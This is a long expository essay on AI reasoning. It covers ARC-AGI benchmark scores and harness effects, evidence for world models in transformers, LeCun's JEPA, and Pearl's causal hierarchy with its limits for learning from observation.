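Some researchers approached the same tasks with very little computation. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and uses each to improve the other for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights on every puzzle and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle, a small-scale application of the compression argument. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card.

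*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, to find the program that best compresses a task's examples. AlexNot scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 a task, less than a five-thousandth of the 2025 contest winner's cost per task. Combined with that winner, a neural system, it reached 31.5% on the contest leaderboard. The winner alone had scored 24% on the private tasks. These two scores may not come from identical tasks, but the gain suggests that the symbolic search solves some puzzles that the neural system does not.

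These systems show that much of the price of a large model's answer is unrelated to the difficulty of the puzzle. They also raise doubts about ARC as a test of general intelligence, because the Tiny Recursive Model beat GPT-4o by 40 points on ARC-AGI-1 even though it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Case and Danger conclude from their own entry that AI should use more symbolic methods, but not return to purely symbolic ones.

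### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and reserves the other 110 for testing. The reserved games are harder and use different mechanics.

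The score measures how much experience a player needs. Thinking is free, and only moves count:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took, and *h* is roughly the median number for people who completed the level on their first attempt. A model that takes 2*h* actions scores 25% on the level. The first level has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on. If a model finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game, taking *h* actions on each, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it scores 10%.

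The claim that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was ARC Prize's condition for keeping a game. At launch, AI systems were scored against the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the technical report uses the median player instead, and lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, compared with 0.25% at launch. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The lower figure is more plausible, because people who gave up score nothing for the levels they missed.

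The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports ARC Prize's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus worked out by its fourth move that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

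Scores then rose quickly, even with the plain harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models:

| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

By November 2026 the record with a minimal harness had reached 81.2%.

### Why Astra has two scores

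Astra's best score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI had explained most of the gap in July, when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The plain harness deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the hidden reasoning and had the model summarize old material (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

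Astra's results at different reasoning settings, which ARC Prize published, fit this explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning effort made little difference when Astra kept its memory but a large difference when it did not, presumably because the model then had to rebuild its understanding at every move. With the plain harness, Astra unexpectedly scored 17.5% at low effort, half its score with no reasoning at all. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

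The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, who also remembered what they had been thinking. The settings that produced it give no help specific to the games, and Chollet accepts settings of this kind. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general features that any customer can use, provided that developers report the settings and cost, but objects to harnesses built around the benchmark. His objection is reasonable, because a harness that Duke University researchers built with knowledge of three of the games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

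Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is the wrong one for measuring progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the plain harness. When both models used the plain harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Astra learned the games with little experience, taking on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, and acknowledges that they did not. People are still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas a human tester received roughly $13 for each game attempted and $5 more for finishing it.

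Astra's working notes show how it managed this. In a game with coloured rods that grow and shrink, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also recorded which point on the screen operated which rod, and in another game it kept a turn counter with the player's position and direction. When ARC Prize ran it in a separate harness that could execute code, Astra wrote small libraries for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. DreamCoder's designers had to build a similar cycle of guessing, testing and reuse into the software.

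### What the scores mean for Chollet's argument

Chollet's criticism of pretraining has held up well. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* notes that models that answer without working through a problem still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of scaling. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason and gave them time to do it.

His view that deep learning needs a separate program search has held up less well. In 2024 he doubted that methods driven by language models would solve ARC. In the plain harness, Astra had no code interpreter or search software, at least none that outsiders could see, yet its 62.7% was far above the score of any published search system on the hidden games. Chollet and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this result with the need for program search. They describe a chain of thought as a program written in natural language, which the model improves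 by trying ideas and correcting them. On that reading, reasoning models already do program synthesis. The description fits Astra's notes, which Marcus likewise took as a vindication of symbols. But if any network that writes out its working counts as doing program synthesis, the theory no longer implies that deep learning lacks something, only that it has to learn to write programs, as Astra has.

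Targeted training is the remaining explanation, and there is some evidence for it. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compared its ARC results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two models it had easily beaten or might have been expected to beat, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC. It did very well on a game built from common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. In February 2026, Chollet predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year, though Astra needed only about six months. He also said that scores would climb fast if the large laboratories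 targeted the benchmark.

If Astra had practiced on similar games, its result would be evidence about games more than about new problems in general. The result would still have value, because Astra had to discover the rules of games it had never seen, and people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. Chollet claims that a model reasons well only where it has plenty of knowledge. The ARC games were meant to require almost none, so Astra's success is evidence against this claim unless its training supplied knowledge of such games. Running Astra on Witness, or on games from designers with no connection to ARC, would help show whether its success depended on that knowledge.

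Chollet has conceded the test but kept his larger claim. He reviewed the post in which ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar" for building causal models of unfamiliar worlds and reaching goals without instructions. ARC Prize added that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings, and that future tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. This is consistent with its position from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. An ARC test can therefore identify abilities a system lacks, but it can never establish that the system has every ability general intelligence requires.

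## World models: whether language models have them or need them

A world model predicts how an environment changes, especially in response to actions. Astra built such models for the ARC games, which have fixed rules and a small grid. LeCun argues that language models have nothing comparable for the physical world, where a falling cup can break in countless ways. This is hard to test partly because people use "world model" to mean several different things.

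### Three meanings on one table

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that writers apply the term "world model" to models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among others. The differences show up in a simple case, where a hand is about to push a full cup standing near the edge of a table.

| What people call a world model | What it might contain | What it can answer | What it cannot answer by itself |
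|---|---|---|---|
| A representation of the present state | The cup is full and 2 cm from the edge | Where is the cup? | What will a push do? |
| A predictor of what follows an action | A hard push sends the cup to the floor nine times in ten, a light one almost never | Which push is safe? | What would the fall look like? |
| A generator of realistic video | A clip of the cup falling and breaking | What might a camera record? | Would a lighter push have been safe? |

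In reinforcement learning, "world model" traditionally means a model that predicts the results of actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The model gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. An agent with this model can predict the results of possible actions before it acts, and choose the best one.

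The meanings of "world model" can overlap. Some video generators take actions as input, so a user can vary how hard a cup is pushed and watch the result. But a generator trained on thousands of clips of falling cups may show a convincing fall even when the push is too light to knock the cup over.

### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction produces a representation of the present state comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any enemy discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", with no board or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues excluded one of the four possible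 opening moves from the training games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the transformer's internal activity whether each square is black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% when they probed an untrained transformer.

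A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's activity. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the activity until the probe read the disc as black. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have partly restored the original board. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, averaging 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, which is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

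Simple linear probes had failed in that study, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work much better when they look for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the Othello board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

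These experiments show that predicting tokens can teach a network more than surface patterns. But they used a world of 64 squares with exact rules and practically unlimited data, and they found mainly a record of the current position inside the network.

### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves in a game are weaker evidence of a world model than they look. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random without looking at the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

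Their main experiment represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between pairs of intersections, some following the shortest route and others wandering at random. Then they ran two tests of whether the networks had learned a coherent map. The first compared different routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same onward journeys from both. The second compared routes that lead to different corners. Here the network should identify which onward journeys are possible from only one of them.

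| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Treats the same corner alike | 10% | 50% |
| Tells different corners apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid trips when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but it failed to give working directions after a few wrong turns. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the other network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map drawn from these altered directions was much closer to Manhattan.

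Training data clearly matters. Perfect routes reveal little about the streets off them, and Othello showed a similar pattern, where a network trained on random games passed both tests but one trained on championship games did badly. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used transformers with 48 layers instead of the 12 in the original shortest-route network, and reports substantial gains from the extra depth. It also avoided trips that required longer planning than the training data, because a network with a sound map may still give bad directions if it plans poorly.

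Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave different answers about which statements could come next, scoring only 21% on consistency. GPT-4 dates from before developers trained models to reason at length, so this result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

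### Orbits without gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions.

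Newton's law makes the gravitational force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions implied a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

The comparison was partly unfair because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. The network therefore had little way to learn the masses that the force formula requires. That does not easily explain why three of the five recovered formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions. Kepler also described orbits accurately without a law of force, and the network's original task required no more than that.

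The same study complicates the Othello result. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample and checked whether they gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without pretraining scored 0.71. In a related test, networks often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. A network can therefore represent the board in a form researchers can read, yet not rely on that representation when it learns something new.

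*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the orbit failure unclear and looks for it in the network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Vafa and colleagues cite a precedent from 2023, when another team recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a network whose design already included his laws of motion. Both lines of work favour the view that neural networks are enough but need different designs or training objectives.

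### A theorem about capable agents

The experiments so far start with a network and look for a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, started from what an agent can do. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictor of what its actions lead to, and that an observer can recover this predictor from the agent's choices alone. The proof rests on these assumptions:

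- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state and has at least two actions to choose from.
- The chances that govern the environment never change.
- For every goal in the range, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

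An example with a cup illustrates the idea of the proof. A robot can nudge a cup and set it upright again. Each nudge has a 70% chance of knocking the cup over, but an observer does not know this probability. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals for the next ten nudges: the cup falls at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. A robot that always picks the more likely goal will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less and "at most *k*" when it is 7 or more. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is about 70%. Repeating this for every state and action gives the observer the whole predictor.

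The estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and goals have up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.105. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take goals of more than 5,500 steps. The guarantee is therefore loose for most realistic agents, but in a simulated environment with 20 states the method recovered the predictor with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

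Agents that are optimized only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The taxi network reached nearly all its destinations with an incoherent map, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to agents that can handle many kinds of goals from wherever they are. The network was good at one kind of goal, finding the shortest trip between two points, and it failed when detours put it somewhere unexpected.

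The result supports LeCun's premise that general intelligence requires a world model, at least in environments like those in the proof. But engineers would not need to build one in, because any agent that became general enough would have acquired one, however it was trained. Whether language models lack a world model then becomes a question about which goals they can reach. The proof leaves open whether an agent actually plans with its world model. It also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as people do, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to them and to agents that act partly at random.

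### LeCun's alternative

In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun argued that next-token prediction works for language but fails for video. A model can give every possible continuation a probability when the vocabulary is finite, he said, but what might happen next in a video is "basically an infinite list of possibilities". He has also cited the amount that a small child sees to argue that text is too limited a source of information.

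A colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Predicting whether a cup will fall off a table takes only a few, such as its position, speed and distance from the edge. A network trained to predict every pixel must also use capacity on the grain of the table and the flicker of the light, which are hard to predict and do not affect the cup. Similarly, when a language model is trained on a detective novel, the culprit's name accounts for almost none of the loss.

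Uncertainty makes the problem of predicting pixels worse. Suppose a pixel will be white (1) if the cup rolls left and black (0) if it rolls right, and both are equally likely. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting grey (0.5), which gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing either colour. Over a whole frame, the result is a blur that matches neither future. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future at a time, which weakens this part of the criticism, but they still have to produce all the irrelevant detail.

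LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the future instead of the future itself. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns what the system sees now, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A target encoder does the same for what comes next or for a hidden part of the scene, y, giving T(y).
3. A predictor P takes E(x), and an action *a* if there is one, and estimates T(y).

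Training reduces the distance between the prediction P(E(x), a) and the target T(y). The encoder can leave out the grain of the table because the system doesn't have to reproduce it.

This kind of training can fail in a way known as collapse. If both encoders turn every scene into the same list of zeros, the predictor can be right every time by outputting zeros, having learned nothing. One remedy is to set the target encoder's weights to a slow average of the main encoder's past weights instead of training them directly, so that training cannot simply change the target to match the prediction. Another, which LeCun helped develop, adds a penalty when the numbers in the summary vary too little between scenes or duplicate one another. Neither remedy guarantees that the summary keeps important details, such as a hairline crack in the cup that may be hard to see and predict but determines whether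 the cup survives the fall.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as the cup in the middle of the table. It then tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action and repeats the process from the new view. It never has to generate an image. DeepMind's MuZero showed earlier that planning without generating images can work in games. According to Zidan and colleagues, MuZero reached superhuman play without knowing the rules by learning to predict only what it needed for planning.

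### V-JEPA 2, AMI Labs and their rivals

The fullest test of LeCun's idea on a robot is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025, while he was still its chief AI scientist. Meta's researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict summaries of the hidden parts. They then trained an action predictor on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms.

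The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. In 65% to 80% of attempts, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them where the goal pictures showed. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a planner built on Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. This difference is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting summaries saves computation. But for longer tasks the researchers had to provide intermediate pictures, which in effect supplied part of the plan. The success rate was also far below what a household would accept.

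LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that AMI was building systems to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Transformer says the company aims to build action predictors that generalise, perhaps even to abstract matters such as entering a new market, and has no plans for revenue. It also says that planning with world models currently works only on fairly short, specific tasks. The V-JEPA 2 results support AMI's approach, but they come from Meta, so they don't show what AMI itself has achieved.

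Other groups are working on interactive video. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move through. The scenes last a few minutes and allow only simple actions, such as walking and jumping. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sells a similar generator. The company acknowledges that both produce "what a viewer would see, not what is", and that a city which looks perfect from the air fails when someone tries to drive through it. That failure illustrates the difference between a video generator and an action predictor.

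Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". He meant that they need much more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves doing laundry. So LeCun's rivals are counting on scale, and LeCun probably is too, since JEPA is a deep neural network that learns from a vast amount of data. If LeCun is right, scaling up pretraining on tokens will not be enough, and neither will adding post-training or a scaffold without a better predictor. Neural networks with a new training objective could still be enough.

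### Replies on behalf of language models

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in the debate with LeCun. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, where the simple goal of leaving more offspring produced complex minds. He pointed out that models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, using internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

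Brown gives a good argument against the view that a simple objective can only produce simple abilities, and the Othello experiments support him. But his argument does not refute LeCun's point about the physical world, since a system can do olympiad mathematics without being able to tell which push will knock a cup off a table. LeCun's evidence that no robot can yet clear a dinner table is also inconclusive, because such a robot needs good hands, fast control and training data that nobody has collected, as well as a world model.

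Another reply is that language models no longer learn only from language. Meta's researchers, for example, attached V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, which could then answer questions about video. LeCun's objection to predicting video token by token does not apply to this model, because it takes in the encoder's summaries of the video and predicts only words. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which is close to what JEPA does. If such hybrids succeed, LeCun will have been right to favor predicting internal states but wrong to call language models a dead end.

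A model can also use a predictor outside its network. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game described entirely in ordinary language. Language models that read the text won about 11% of their games, and often lost because they failed to keep track of the position. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the game won about 79%. Alaswad and colleagues take this as support for world models, but the trained agents had both an exact record of the position and practice at the game, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

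Their method also suggests a remedy. They built the simulator from the written rules, and a language model with a code interpreter might do the same, much as Astra wrote programs to predict the guards in its maze. For a game or a warehouse with known rules, such a simulator may be the only world model a system needs. Nobody has written down the rules of an ordinary kitchen, so a simulator that could predict where a wet cup will slide would have to be learned from experience or video.

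## Causal reasoning and the limits of learning from observation

A system that watches videos of a kitchen can learn what tends to happen there, and a robot that pushes a cup learns what pushing does. Knowing what tends to happen may not reveal what an action would do, because events often occur together without either causing the other. Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, argued that observation alone cannot teach a system the effects of actions, and that deep learning by itself therefore cannot reach human-level intelligence.

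### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | Example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Records of what happened |
| Doing (intervention) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | An experiment, or a causal model |
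| Imagining otherwise (counterfactuals) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | A model of how each outcome comes about |

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are both on half the time and both off the other half. In one design, a coin toss sets X, and a sensor makes Y copy it. In another, a hidden coin toss sets both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

| Probability | X causes Y | A hidden coin sets both |
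|---|---|---|
| Both lamps are on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps are off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y is on when someone sees that X is on | 1 | 1 |
| Y is on when someone forces X on | 1 | 1/2 |

Someone watching years of video could not tell the designs apart, but anyone who forces X on and sees Y stay dark knows that X does not control Y. Pearl writes the probability in the last row as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The do-operator replaces the rule that normally sets X with the constant 1 and leaves every other rule alone. Y therefore comes on in the first design, where it still copies X, while in the second it still follows the hidden coin.

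*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with that symptom and seldom to others. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. In the records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. A network that fitted the records perfectly would therefore still be dangerous to use for deciding who should get the drug.

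Experiments have limits too. Suppose that in a trial of another drug, half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The trial results are the same either way. If a patient took the drug and died, the probability that they would have lived without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and nobody can go back and treat that patient differently to find out.

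### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps between levels are the normal case. Their theorem covers structural causal models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. A structural causal model has hidden background variables, a probability distribution over them, and a function for each observed variable that sets its value from the background variables and other observed variables.

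A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that agrees with that model about the lower level also agrees with it about the higher one. The theorem states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero (Lebesgue measure generalises length and volume), under a suitable encoding that treats models as the same if they agree at all three levels. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of having a collapse.

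Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention, because for any model there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In rare cases, observations and experiments together do determine every counterfactual. The first pair of lamps is one such case, because Y always copies X.

This is a problem for anyone who expects more scale to be enough, because Bareinboim and colleagues point out that more data and computation cannot supply information that the lower level lacks. But they also warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Researchers can draw causal conclusions from observations if they add assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also describe such assumptions as a requirement of the field in *Causal Inference*. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021)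 explains that researchers often overcome this limit by considering only models that satisfy certain causal assumptions, sometimes based on expert knowledge.

In the medical example, recording who is resistant would be enough to work out what share of people would survive if everyone took the drug, without an experiment, assuming that nothing else affects both treatment and survival. Among people who take the drug, survival is 100% for the resistant, who make up a quarter of the population, and 0% for the rest. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25%, which is the correct figure.

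Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough to infer the direction of a cause. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer are each correlated with wet grass but not with each other. If wet grass caused rain, the sprinkler would also be correlated with rain, unless several effects happened to cancel out exactly. If we assume there is no such coincidence, we can conclude that wet grass does not cause rain.

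### Pearl's argument against curve fitting

Pearl's 2018 argument applies the difference between the levels to machine learning:

1. Human-level intelligence requires answers to questions about actions and about what would have happened otherwise.
2. Observations alone cannot answer those questions, however many there are.
3. Deep learning only fits functions to observations.
4. Therefore deep learning cannot reach human-level intelligence unless it also has a causal model.

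Pearl adds that the training objective makes no difference if a system only optimises some property of the observed data. If he is right, the argument applies to LeCun's encoder, trained on internet video, as much as to next-token prediction. It does not apply to the second stage of V-JEPA 2's training, which used recordings of robot arms and the actions that moved them.

The second premise is sound if "alone" means without causal assumptions. The third premise fairly described networks that classify photographs, but it does not fit systems that learn by acting. Pearl proposed giving machines explicit tools for causal reasoning, which would make them partly non-neural. The argument does not show that these tools are necessary, because a neural network might get the missing information from experiments.

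### Causal information in text

Language models raise a different problem for the third premise. Their training text includes reports of experiments, instructions, accounts of repairs and explanations of why things happened. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that data from an experiment are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. The theorem also does not prevent a network from predicting words about causes, since a sentence such as "the prisoner would still have died" can appear in the training data like any other.

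Pearl accepted this point in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). Asked whether AI programs were still on the lowest level, he answered that the restrictions no longer held for systems trained on text. He said he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had overlooked the causal information in text.

Pearl tested ChatGPT on a puzzle from a book he co-wrote, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the other soldier's shot would still have killed him. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected to have to prompt it from scratch for a problem with the same structure about inoculations.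 That is a claim about generalisation, which experiments can test, and his proof no longer supports it.

### Learning how to experiment

Text might describe known causes without preparing a model well to find new ones. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a transformer that learned only by imitating an expert. In each episode, five variables had a new set of causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

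In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to discover this itself. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

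In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even when the expert had never explored that combination in the training data.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned a procedure from passive data but obtained new information by intervening. Observation alone was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues kept the network from intervening during the test. Similarly, someone who has read about testing electrical circuits could identify the design of the two lamps, but only by forcing one of them on.

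They also tested Chinchilla, a language model without post-training, on a text game. The objects in the game differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule rewarded choosing the object that was unique in one of these respects. Before choosing, the model could alter objects to test a guess about the rule. Its prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three possible rules. Chinchilla could still discover and use the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

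The experiments contradict the claim that passive training can never prepare a system to investigate causes. They are much weaker evidence that a model could investigate a disease or an economy. The tasks had few variables and no feedback loops, the experiments a model could run were simple, and the training data showed an expert performing good ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn by acting to be more robust.

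Post-training and scaffolds let models act. A programming agent that changes one line and reruns a failing test performs an intervention. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths". He argued that a machine that learns from its own moves cannot infer anything about a move it has not tried or combine the effects of two actions. This claim is too strong, since game-playing networks routinely choose good moves in positions that were not in their training, although no theorem guarantees that they will generalise correctly.

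### Tests of language models

Researchers disagreed over whether early tests showed language models reasoning about causes or recalling what people had written about them. A researcher who worked on the best-known favourable study said in Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* that he had expected the models to fail. He asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, then whether lung cancer causes smoking, and was surprised to get the right answer both times.

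*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman et al., 2023) found that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat existing algorithms on several causal tasks. One task was to decide which of two named quantities causes the other, and the best method scored 97%. Conventional algorithms work this out from measurements, whereas the language models could use information about the named quantities from their training text. This makes the models useful to a scientist who needs a first guess, but the result is poor evidence that they can discover causes from data.

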